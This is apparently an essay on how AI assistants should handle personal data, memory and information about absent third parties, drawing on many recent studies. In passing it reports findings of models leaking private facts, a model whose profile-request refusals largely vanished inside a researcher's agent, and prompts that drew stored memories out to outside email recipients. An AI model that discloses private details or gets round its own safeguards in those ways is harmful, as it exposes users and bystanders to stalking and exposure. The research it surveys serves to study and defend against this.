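Suppose Maya takes her medication at 8 am and 8 pm and is flying somewhere eight hours ahead. If she stays on home time, her doses will fall at 4 pm and 4 am. A helpful assistant works this out, suggests how to move the doses towards waking hours while keeping them about twelve hours apart, and reminds her to carry the tablets in her hand luggage. It also mentions that lost sleep can bring on seizures, so an overnight flight needs some planning. How far she can safely shift a dose depends on the drug, so the assistant suggests she ask her pharmacist about that. A guarded assistant just tells her to see a professional about her condition,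 which leaves her without a plan for the 4 am dose.

Generic answers can also be less safe, because advice that suits most people may not suit a particular user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares two safety ratings of ChatGPT's replies in 5,657 real conversations with 427 users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. One rating was based on each reply alone, and the other also took account of what the user had revealed about their health in earlier conversations. The share of replies rated high-risk was 1.35 to 1.64 times as large when that history was included. Similarly, in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), health advice for moderately vulnerable users scored about 5 out of 7 for safety when rated without their circumstances and about 4 with them, though the extra context did not lower the scores for the least vulnerable users. These results show that a reply written for an average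 person carries more risk for people whose circumstances are unusual, and who therefore have the most reason to mention them. They do not prove that an assistant with the full history would have given better advice.

Taheri and colleagues interviewed twelve disabled adults, five of whom had told an assistant about a physical constraint and then received advice that ignored it. One, who has muscular dystrophy, told the assistant they felt unwell, and it suggested they get up and take a walk. When the researchers asked how they disclosed a disability, six participants first described giving an instruction, such as asking for text that a screen reader can handle. An assistant that avoids such details because they are sensitive fails to follow the user's instruction.

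People confided in chatbots well before assistants had memory. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Automatic detection found identifying details in over 70 percent of queries, although this includes the names of organisations and of characters in stories. Almost 15 percent touched on sensitive matters that these detectors miss, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Identifying details also appeared in 48 percent of translation requests, probably because people paste in whole documents. The researchers wanted chatbots to nudge users into sharing less. A nudge in the app before the user presses send might keep a passport number out of the chat, but by the time the assistant is composing its answer, it is too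 late.

Users seem to draw a similar line between using their data to help them and sharing it with others. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, respondents rated their willingness to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise answers at 63 out of 100 on average. They rated the appropriateness of scenarios in which their conversations went to an outside body at only 38 out of 100.

### When the assistant writes to someone else

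The assistant should pass on a fact about Maya only if she asked it to include the fact or the recipient needs it for the purpose she gave. Her diagnosis therefore belongs on the clinic's form but not in the email about Thursday.

Models have often misjudged which facts about a user to share. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) invented ten people and gave models about 147 facts about each, on subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. The models then wrote messages for up to 49 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 judged which facts belonged in each message, answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. On average, each task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

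Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a model included. The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, after running every task five times. These are the results for six of the eight models:

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
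| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The violation rate is cumulative, so it grows with use. With one run per task, GPT-5's rate was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent after forty. It reached 25.1 percent when each of the forty tasks was run five times. If a fact has probability *p* of leaking in one attempt, the probability that it leaks at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 5 percent chance per attempt becomes about 23 percent over five attempts. An assistant can seem discreet in any one email and still expose a good deal of information over a year.

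Some leaks were bizarre. One message told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, and another gave emergency room staff the details of a withheld bonus. In many tasks, though, the model picked the right subject but disclosed too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82 percent of the financial facts it needed and 14 percent of those it didn't need.

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a trade-off between leaking less and doing the task well. When they prompted GPT-5 to share less, it also left out necessary facts. But differences between models suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed, since GPT-5's responses were about as complete as Qwen3 32B's and leaked little more than a third as much. The test was also hard, because the prompt included every memory and instructed the model to take them into account, and the model couldn't ask the user anything. Training has already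 improved on these results. In *It Takes Two* (2026), it lowered a small model's violation rate after 48 tasks from about 26 percent to below 5 percent.

A longer exchange gives the assistant more chances to leak the user's information. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights as agents acting for a user. Each talked to another agent in a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. The people and tasks came from *CIMemories*, with ten users, nine possible partners for each and 49 tasks, making 4,410 combinations. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6 percent of the facts it should have withheld when each agent spoke once, and about 4.9 percent over six turns. With 84 facts to withhold, that would be an increase from about one leaked fact per conversation to about four. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below roughly 1 percent at both lengths, but in the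 six-turn conversations it passed on only about a quarter of what the tasks required.

The results from Sharma and colleagues give some reason to doubt their conclusion that capability and leakage go together in current systems. They tested only fairly small models from two families. One of their prompts also cut leakage by about 61 percent on average with almost no change in completeness, although it barely helped some models. That prompt told the agent to think about the sender, the recipient and the task before sharing anything. The strictest *CIMemories* prompt told the model to share only the bare minimum, which may be why it reduced completeness more. Leakage was highest in the first turn or two, so an assistant should decide what it may share before it starts the conversation.

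Asking the user is most often worth the interruption when sharing a personal detail could help them but they might not want it shared. Suppose Maya has the assistant negotiate a flight change with an airline's AI agent. Mentioning her epilepsy might get her a better flight time, but she may not want the airline to know, and the assistant can't take the information back afterwards. It can ask her once at the start and use her answer throughout the negotiation. It doesn't need to ask when filling in a clinic's form that plainly requires the diagnosis, or when writing an email that works just as well without it. If Maya reads drafts before they go out, the assistant can skip the question and point out the sensitive line in the draft.

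### When memory brings the data back

Seven of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad that an assistant remembered their disability, because it saved them from explaining it again. But assistants also brought up the same facts where they weren't wanted. One participant had mentioned that caregivers set things out for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past these additions.

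Before using a remembered fact, the assistant should check whether it would change what a good answer contains. Maya's epilepsy is irrelevant to where to hold a friend's birthday dinner, but it matters a great deal if she asks about scuba-diving courses, because a seizure underwater could drown her. She may not think to mention the condition months after the conversation about her flight.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases where the question was about one part of the user's life and the memories were about others. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53 percent of cases, with a range from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for a version of Qwen3. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the researchers searched for cases likely to make models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. In another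 100 cases, where the answer needed a memory, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of the relevant memories 23 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2 percent of these, but it misused irrelevant memories in 18 percent of the first 200 cases.

Filtering memories before the model sees them can make its answers worse. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only the memories close in meaning to the question. As they tightened the filter, misuse fell from 50 percent to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Such a filter could easily drop Maya's epilepsy when she asks about diving, since the two subjects have little in common on the surface. Having a second language model pick the memories did less damage, but misuse fell only to 31 percent, which leaves much of the judgement to the model that writes the answer.

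Asking Maya for permission to use a memory is rarely worthwhile, because only she sees the reply and she can correct it. The assistant can instead say briefly where the fact came from, for instance that she mentioned epilepsy when planning a flight. One interviewee wanted assistants to do this. Asking is more useful when the assistant can't tell whom a request is about. Another interviewee, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had saved a client's details as facts about the interviewee. So if Maya asks which sleeping tablets would suit someone on a long flight, the assistant should ask whether she means herself.

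The assistant should also ask Maya before saving a diagnosis, since she might never notice that it had saved one. Saving only the practical need, such as doses twelve hours apart, would reveal less but wouldn't help with the diving course. Maya can decide which to save better than the assistant can.

### When the assistant infers what the user never said

Maya chose to mention her epilepsy, but she can't choose what the assistant infers about her. Suppose she asks about morning nausea and a week later asks whether folic acid is safe with her epilepsy medication. The assistant might guess that she is pregnant. The guess could be wrong, or she might not have told anyone yet. The guess could also matter medically, because some epilepsy drugs can harm a fetus.

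The assistant should check whether she has said she is pregnant and, if she hasn't, whether a good answer depends on it. Here it does, and the assistant can cover the possibility without asserting it. It can explain that some epilepsy drugs carry risks in pregnancy, and that anyone who is or might be pregnant should speak to their neurologist soon and not stop the drug on their own. It shouldn't congratulate her, save the guess or pass it to anyone else. It should ask directly only when conditional advice would be unsafe or too vague to use. None of the participants in the disability study suggested that assistants should ask about disability, and one was uncomfortable with profiling questions.

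Sensitive inferences can come from facts that look harmless one at a time. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who notes an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, then comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. They gave a small model 288 artificial cases of this kind, each with an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact and an instruction not to volunteer private information. Across six memory systems, its answers stated the full fact in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, counting only those where this happened in at least two of three attempts. The figure was 22.9 percent when the model had the complete history and zero when it had none. Screening each fact when the assistant saves it can't prevent this, because no single conversation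 contains the secret, so the assistant has to check what its answer reveals as it writes.

Saved inferences need particular care because they can affect later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memories mentioned earlier, also found psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, in 52 percent of the entries. Most entries stayed close to what the user had said, but 16 percent were not directly grounded in it. GPT-4o did much of the sorting, so these figures are approximate. Taheri and colleagues recommend that an assistant show people what it has inferred about a disability and let them confirm, correct or discard it. That is a good rule for anything the assistant is going to save, but showing Maya every passing guess would confront her with things she may not want to discuss.

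### Whether users have really agreed

Someone could object that this default relies on very weak consent, since users rarely foresee what will happen to their data later. One of the twelve people in the disability study learned only during the interview that assistants have memory. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes ten computer science students doing tasks such as drafting emails with a simulated ChatGPT, using material that contained personal details. The students mostly focused on the task and showed little concern for privacy.

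The objection is right about consent but doesn't justify refusals. If the assistant declined to discuss Maya's epilepsy, the provider could still store her message and train on it, so she would lose the help without being any safer. Controls on what is stored and who receives it deal with the later uses directly. In a second session, Hadi Nezhad and colleagues added a panel that flagged personal details before a message was sent, offered to remove, replace or generalise them, and showed the settings for memory and training. The students then did more to protect the data, sometimes by hand. Ten students are too few to generalise from, and they always got the panel second, so practice may explain part of the change. But the panel worked on messages before they left the computer, whereas a refusal comes after the message has been sent.

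Limits on recipients matter because notice and consent do little to make sharing acceptable. In Tran and colleagues' scenarios, sharing conversations without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by only about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking in advance. The estimated rating was only about 41 even when a hospital received anonymised conversations, with consent, to improve users' experience with AI.

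People may not use the controls they are given. Eight interviewees in the disability study discussed a switch on each message for whether the assistant should remember it, and four didn't want one. One said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant. Others preferred limits on who could see stored information or how long it was kept. Most people will probably keep the default settings, so these should be protective, for example by keeping health data out of memory unless the user asks to save it. Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's stated policy is already much the same, but that ChatGPT had saved health information about many of the users they studied. The objection is strongest here, because Maya depends on her provider to enforce its own policy, and if it doesn't, her assistant can't make up for that by being less helpful.

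## Handling what users say about absent people

Many of the problems people bring to an assistant involve somebody else. A man who asks whether his mother should still be driving has to mention her dementia and the new dents in her car. Someone who wants a pay rise has to describe their boss, and nobody can get much advice about a relationship without saying what their partner did. An assistant that avoided other people's personal data would be useless for these requests. An assistant needs a way to tell such ordinary requests from the few that could hurt the absent person.

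### How often users bring other people in

Users were already describing other people in ChatGPT's first months. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues read 200 conversations from December 2022 to March 2023 that people had shared through a browser extension. They found personal data in 106 of them and noted whether it was about the user, someone else or both. They describe disclosing other people's data as "common" in tasks that involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions, including the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. Another wanted help analysing messages from patients, but first replaced every name with a placeholder. The figure of 106 is weak evidence about users in general, because the researchers oversampled conversations in which software had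 detected a lot of personal data.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, up to January 2026. They used GPT-4o to label the messages and found personal data in 22 percent of exchanges. Information about family and friends was the second most common kind, at 12.8 percent, after locations and ahead of health. The paper gives these as shares of all exchanges, but the five most common kinds add up to about 60 percent, so they are more likely shares of the exchanges that contained personal data. If so, family and friends came up in about 3 percent of all exchanges, or more than 70 exchanges per person, in histories that covered about two years on average. The total for absent people should be higher, since bosses and landlords probably don't count as family or friends.

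Other large studies don't separate users' own data from data about the people they mention. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, found private data in 8 percent of 100,342 publicly shared conversations, but counted a phone number the same way whether it belonged to the user or the user's ex-husband.

### Four questions about a request

A developer can have the assistant work through four questions in order:

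1. Does the assistant use the information only to help the user understand or respond to something?
2. Does the request add new facts or inferences about the absent person?
3. Does it send the information to a new audience?
4. Does it serve monitoring, exposure or pressure?

Suppose Maya asks how to bring up her brother's debt without starting an argument. The assistant should answer fully and use the details she gave about him, because they only help her respond to him and don't leave the conversation. It doesn't need to comment on his privacy. It might suggest that she thank him for telling her before she asks what he owes and to whom, and that she decide beforehand whether she is willing to lend him anything. If she is, paying a creditor directly is safer than giving him cash.

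Maya then pastes in three months of her brother's messages and asks for a summary. He sent them to her, so a summary contains nothing she couldn't read herself, and OpenAI's published rules make an exception for transforming text the user supplied. The assistant should write the summary without overstating anything. If he wrote that he might have to ask their father for money, the assistant shouldn't write that he plans to, because Maya may act on it. If he also mentioned that his wife has lost her job, the assistant should include that only if it's relevant to what Maya wants to know.

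Next Maya asks whether he is an addict, which calls for a new inference about his health. DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, lists nine signs of gambling disorder, such as betting more to win back losses and lying about it, and requires at least four within a year for a diagnosis. The assistant can go through the signs, say which ones fit her account and point out that she has seen only part of his life. This helps her decide what to do without labelling him. Refusing to speculate at all could do harm. Some Parkinson's drugs can cause compulsive gambling, so if he has recently started one, Maya should urge him to call his doctor. But the assistant shouldn't save "gambling disorder" to memory or put it in a message to anyone else, because readers would take the guess for a fact. Searching for him online would also add new facts and raise separate problems.

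### When the information reaches new people

Maya now wants to post about the debt in the family group chat. How people react to this kind of message depends a good deal on how much it reveals. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 people in the United States to judge messages that passed on private information, from the position of the sender, the recipient or the person concerned. All 60 scenarios broke a privacy norm, and each came in nine versions that varied in how detailed they were and how easily they identified the person. Across all the answers, released as the dataset *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), participants accepted 74 percent of the vague, anonymous versions but only 29 percent of the detailed versions that named the person. One participant, imagining a friend telling someone else about the participant's own recent trauma, accepted the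 general versions and rejected the more detailed ones.

Leaving out the name won't help in a family group, since everyone knows whom Maya means, but the assistant can still leave out detail. It could draft a message saying that her brother is having a hard few months and would be glad of a call, and ask Maya once whether he is happy for the family to know about the money. If she says he is, the assistant should write the fuller version. It should also do so, even if he would object, if their parents are about to remortgage their house to lend him money, because they need to know what the loan is for. The assistant can't check either claim, but it doesn't need to, because Maya could type the message herself in a minute and refusing would hardly protect him.

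Posting the message is a bigger step than drafting it, so if the assistant can post to the group itself, it should show Maya the exact text and wait for her approval. Guo and colleagues found that participants were less willing to accept identifying details when the sender's AI agent shared them than when the sender did.

The assistant would probably do badly if it instead tried to predict what the brother would accept. Guo and colleagues tested 12 models on predicting the choices in *CIDER*. The best, GPT-5.4, was right 72 percent of the time when given six earlier scenarios showing what the same person had accepted, compared with about half the time for random guessing. An assistant normally has no such record for an absent person. Maya has known her brother all her life, so asking her is better than guessing.

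Models can also overlook some of the people a message affects. If Maya's draft says that her brother took the money from his wife's savings, it exposes his wife too. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 97 short scenarios in which one person's data also revealed something about others, such as a group photo or a shared calendar. Six of the models recognised more than 90 percent of the time that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74 percent at identifying the others it affected. These were older models with downloadable weights, so current assistants may well do better. The high scores for recognising shared data are less impressive because the correct answer was always yes. Sharing was also wrong in every scenario, so a model that always objected would have got full marks for judging appropriateness.

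Sometimes a user wants to share information about other people with a new audience. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist who gave ChatGPT other people's WhatsApp messages for help drafting an article. Reporters often have good reason to publish what someone would prefer to hide, so the assistant should help with the draft. It can also ask whether the people in the messages agreed to be named, which a good editor would want to know.

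### Monitoring, exposure and pressure

Suppose Maya suspects that her brother is still betting. She knows his banking password and asks the assistant to log in every week and list his spending without him knowing. The assistant should refuse. Her worry doesn't give her a right to his account, logging in without permission is a crime in many countries, and he may stop confiding in her if he finds out.

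The assistant should also suggest things Maya can do openly. Many British banks let customers block gambling payments, and Britain's GamStop scheme lets people bar themselves from licensed betting sites. Her brother would have to set these up himself, but she can offer to sit with him while he does. He might also agree to show her his statements once a month. If he asks her for more money, she can say no without knowing anything about his spending.

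The assistant should likewise refuse to write a message threatening to tell his employer about the debt unless he repays her. It should still help her write a firm request for repayment, with a date and an amount. The request also puts some pressure on him, but it relies on what he owes her rather than on his fear of exposure.

Monitoring can look harmless on the first three questions. Suppose that every evening Maya types in when her brother left the house and whom he met, and asks the assistant to keep a timeline. This is surveillance, even though she is the only reader, every fact comes from her, and she may believe that it helps her understand him. The assistant therefore has to consider the purpose of a request even when nothing else about it seems wrong. But worried relatives often mention when someone came home, so the assistant shouldn't treat Maya as a stalker because of a single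 message like that.

### What memory should keep

Maya may come back a month later to say that the conversation with her brother went badly. If the assistant remembers his gambling debt, she doesn't have to explain it again, but he never agreed to let a company keep a record of it. The record may also go out of date if he pays off the debt, and he can't correct it if he doesn't know it exists.

A saved debt could also come up in almost any conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues cite evidence from extracted system prompts, the hidden instructions a model receives, that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The assistant would then have the debt available when Maya asks for birthday present ideas, or when her brother borrows her phone to look something up.

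In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured how much personal information five AI products keep. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, all of which have memory on by default. Posing as two invented people, they worked 83 personal details into ordinary requests and never asked the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chat histories, left the saved memories in place and checked what remained. ChatGPT had kept 81 percent of the details, including 86 percent of those about family. Copilot had kept 40 percent, Gemini 34 percent and Claude 31 percent. The pages where users can inspect their memories showed about 20 percent less than the products had stored, so a user who wanted to remove a relative's details might not find them all.

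OpenAI's rule against saving sensitive facts unasked may not keep Maya's brother's debt out of the assistant's memory. Dash and colleagues describe a policy of saving lasting and useful facts, regardless of whom they are about, and the debt could easily count as one. They found names in 41 percent of the ChatGPT memories that contained personal data, but they didn't count how many of those names belonged to people other than the user. Some research designs also fail to separate the user's data from other people's. *EP-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory that adjusts what it reveals according to the user's relationships, but it treats privacy as "user-owned". Maya would then decide who hears about the debt, although the theory of joint ownership that the design draws on would give her brother a say too.

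A developer has at least four options:

| Option | What the assistant would save | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | His name, what he owes, and that their parents don't know | The secret can come up in any later conversation |
| Keep only what concerns the user | Maya has lent him money and wants to stay on good terms | She has to explain the background again |
| Store without names | A relative of Maya's has a gambling debt | People who know the family can guess who it is |
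| Delete after the task | Nothing | Maya starts from scratch, and traces may remain |

Removing names is the least useful of these. The record is in Maya's account, and if she has only one brother, a few details are enough to identify him. Personal details can also be inferred from text that doesn't state them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people, removed messages in which users stated their demographic details, and had a model infer those details from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. An absent person appears in far fewer messages than the user, so there is less to infer from, but one message may be enough to reveal a relative's secret.

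Deletion is the best way to protect the brother if it works. But Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours, and still extracted some personal details from all five products. An assistant that never records the debt is therefore safer than one that records it and deletes it later. The provider also has to keep the original conversation out of memory, since some products draw on past chats as well as saved entries.

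For a secret like the debt, the best default is to save only what concerns Maya. She can ask the assistant to save more, but it should give that entry an end date, because debts and illnesses change. A ban on saving any sensitive fact about another person would go too far. If Maya mentions that her niece is allergic to peanuts, the assistant should remember it the next time she plans a family meal. The allergy is health data about a child who never agreed to have it saved, but her parents tell people about it so that they will remember. Maya's brother, by contrast, told her about the debt in confidence and wouldn't expect it to affect her restaurant bookings. A developer could also let users turn off the saving of facts about other people. One of the disabled adults interviewed by Taheri and colleagues wanted to turn off one category of stored information and keep the rest.

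Stored details can also reach people the user didn't mean to share them with. When Jarin and colleagues used prompts meant to draw out memories while Gemini was writing and sending emails, the details they were looking for reached an outside recipient 31.9 percent of the time. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues recall an older case, in which people accused the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda of leaking addresses and bank details from its training data, which came from the messaging app KakaoTalk. The chatbot's maker had got the messages from users of a dating-advice app who had uploaded their chats with partners, so one side of each conversation came from someone who had uploaded nothing.

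### Nobody speaks for the brother

Maya's brother can't give his side, so the assistant has only her account, and its maker trained it to be useful to her. He may have already repaid half the money, or she may be blaming betting for a debt that came from a failed business. Someone who worries about this might want the assistant to act as his advocate and hold back whenever he would probably object.

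Withholding advice from Maya would do little for her brother, because the assistant reveals his debt to nobody new by advising her. He would gain more if she handled the conversation well, and the assistant can help by asking what he has said about the debt or mentioning another explanation that fits the facts. He also has an interest in the story not spreading and in nobody spying on him. The assistant can protect those interests in his absence by asking the questions about new audiences and monitoring.

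A strict rule about other people also makes an assistant measurably less helpful. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) describes agents in a shared virtual world that answered one person's questions about another. Without any privacy instruction, one model revealed things the other person had never said aloud in 47.5 percent of the cases that tested this. An instruction to use only what people had said aloud cut that to 24.4 percent. With that instruction, the model answered 61.5 percent of a set of 39 questions about public information, down from 75 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A stricter instruction, which called each person's profile confidential, cut disclosure to 8.8 percent, but the model then answered only 20.5 percent of the questions about public information. The added protection could justify that loss when an agent has facts the questioner doesn't know. But Maya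 supplied the facts herself, so the same rule would deny her advice without keeping any information from her.

Refusing to discuss absent people does the most harm to users whose problem is what somebody else does to them. A woman who thinks her partner may be dangerous has to describe him. The nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed a questionnaire, the Danger Assessment, to estimate how likely an abused woman is to be killed by her partner. Most of its questions are about him, including whether he owns a gun, has a job, uses drugs or has ever choked her. An assistant that declined to discuss his drug use or mental health because he wasn't there to agree would ignore some of the best evidence of the danger she is in. It also shouldn't urge her to consider his side, although that may be good advice for Maya.

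The woman may want to keep a dated record of what her partner does, which can later help her get a court order. This resembles Maya's timeline of her brother's evenings, but the woman is recording what someone does to her, while Maya's timeline covers parts of her brother's life that don't involve Maya. The assistant should help the woman with her record and suggest keeping it somewhere her partner can't find it.

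Abusers use assistants too, and some describe themselves as the victim. The assistant can't tell from one account who is lying. It can give help that is safe in either case, such as explaining how to leave the house quickly, reach a helpline or apply for a protection order, since a court will examine the application before granting the order in full. It should refuse to find out where the other person is staying or to get into their phone, however convincing the story is. A real victim may have a good reason to want an abuser's location, so refusing will let some victims down. They can still go to the police or a domestic abuse service, which can check the story before acting on it.

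## Handling requests to find information about a person

When Maya asks for advice about her brother's debt, she supplies the facts herself, so refusing to help would protect nobody. If she asks the assistant to find out what else he owes, the assistant would be giving her new information about him. Refusing might then protect him, because she would have to search for it herself or go without.

People often look each other up for good reasons, such as checking whether a landlord owns the flat, what a politician said about a tax, or whether someone they are about to meet for a date gave a real name. But an assistant that answered every such request would also help stalkers.

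### What the assistant adds

An assistant can answer a question about a person from its training or from a web search. Models memorise some contact details during training. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested the Pythia research models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. When given the words that came just before each one in the original document, the largest model reproduced 13.6 percent exactly and the smallest 2.7 percent. Few users would happen to type those words, so ordinary questions should draw out much less, but memorisation increased with model size and longer training.

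For most people, an AI model can reveal more through web search than from memory. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the names and affiliations of 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. Without web search, GPT-4o offered about four facts per person, none of them correct. With search, it offered about eight, and 71 percent were correct. Two Chinese models also behaved differently with search. Without it, Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70 percent of the requests and Qwen3 Coder refused 97 percent, but neither refused any with it. They may have refused because they lacked information rather than out of concern for privacy, but either way they refused only when they could reveal little.

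Chen and colleagues also built an agent that used what it found to decide what to search for next. Running on GPT-4o, it found about 70 facts per person in just over five minutes, and 92 percent were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes to find about 15, all correct. Researchers leave an unusually full public record, so the agent would probably find less about most people.

Using an assistant to search for information about a person makes the aggregation that Solove warned about quick and easy. Suppose Maya's running club posts its Tuesday route, a local paper once photographed her outside her flooded house, and a fundraising page mentions her epilepsy. From these, the assistant could write a profile that nobody had published before, and a stranger could learn from it where she lives, when she is out, and that she might have a seizure on her run. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people,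 who rated this kind of combined profile as more invasive than facts inferred from a single text.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though much of the information in such records was available to anyone who visited the right courthouses. The Court held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, which is lost when the records are compiled into a single summary.

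Searching can also identify someone who writes anonymously. Maya might ask questions on an epilepsy forum under an invented name, and a colleague might wonder who she is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the identifying details from the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then asked an AI agent to work out who they were. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are easier to find than people who are hiding. The success rate would therefore be lower for the people with the most to lose from being identified. Wrong answers matter too, because they could attribute Maya's posts to another woman.

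An assistant should refuse to unmask a private person who posts anonymously. Refusing will stop a curious colleague but probably not a determined attacker, because much of the work of identifying someone looks like ordinary summarising. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode refused all 30 requests for a profile, but the same model refused only about 3 percent when it ran inside their agent. Providers therefore also need to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

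Assistants sometimes suggest searches for personal information that nobody requested. In *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes how Kalie Robins shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, and Meta AI then began prompting her to investigate information about her own family. An assistant has no good reason to suggest this, least of all about children.

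### Why "it is public" does not settle the matter

Under contextual integrity, even a public record has norms about who uses it and for what. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example of American voting records. Anyone can find out whether a person voted, yet many people would feel that a researcher who printed the names in a newspaper had done something wrong. The theory can explain this, because printing the list changes who receives the information and on what terms.

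An assistant can reveal more about a person than a phone book could, because it can search everywhere at once and add a photograph and a workplace. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, recalls that American cities once delivered nearly everyone's number and address to every home, and nobody thought it strange. But each directory covered one area, people could pay for an unlisted number, and a reader who had only a number couldn't easily find its owner.

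Making public records easier to access can also defeat their purpose. *How public should public records be* (University of Washington, 2012) reported research suggesting that online access to records of political donations and property sales could make some people less willing to take part in public life. If so, a donation register meant to keep politics honest would also discourage some legitimate donors.

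When Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants whether investigating public information about someone violates privacy, the answers ranged from no invasion to a severe one. Public opinion therefore doesn't give developers a clear rule, and they will do better to consider the person's public role, the type of data, the purpose of the request and how easily someone could use the answer to do harm.

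Suppose Maya is choosing a new neurologist. The assistant should tell her where a doctor trained, which hospital employs them and whether a regulator has disciplined them, because all of this belongs to the doctor's public role. The doctor's home address and their children's school are not part of that role, even if they are easy to find. Someone who appeared in the news once, for example as a witness to a crash, has a much smaller public role, which shrinks over time.

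Purpose matters more when the person has no public role. In England and Wales, anyone can pay a small fee to search a register of court judgments for unpaid debts. If Maya's brother lives there and has asked her for a large loan, the assistant can explain how to search it, since checking a borrower is one of the register's main uses. It might also suggest that she ask him first. If she wants to post the judgments in the family group chat, the assistant shouldn't help, even though the record is public.

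Some personal data is so dangerous to disclose that the risk outweighs most reasons a user might give for wanting it. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online investigation firm, to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then drove there and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that a work address is not private if the public can readily see where the person works, but that an investigator must still take reasonable care before disclosing someone's information to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable result. OpenAI's rule on private information likewise applies even when the information is already online.

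An assistant should not give out a private person's home address, personal phone number or daily movements just because a search can find them. It can usually meet an honest need in another way. If Maya wants to contact an old school friend, the assistant can look for a professional profile or suggest going through a mutual acquaintance, and help her write a message that the friend can choose to answer or ignore.

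### The phone number cases of 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Novak recounts one of her cases, in which a software developer in Israel began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. *Requests to delete data leaked by AI assistants grow 400%*, on apd.cat, reports that another person wrote on Reddit about calls from strangers who wanted a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. The 400% figure comes from DeleteMe, a company that sells data removal, and refers to customer queries about generative AI. It shows growing worry, but we can't tell how many people it represents without a starting number.

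Guo also covered research at the University of Washington, where the doctoral student Yael Eiger, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, is studying how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) describes the work as ongoing and links to Guo's article rather than to a paper. It is too early to say from this research how often chatbots give a stranger the right number.

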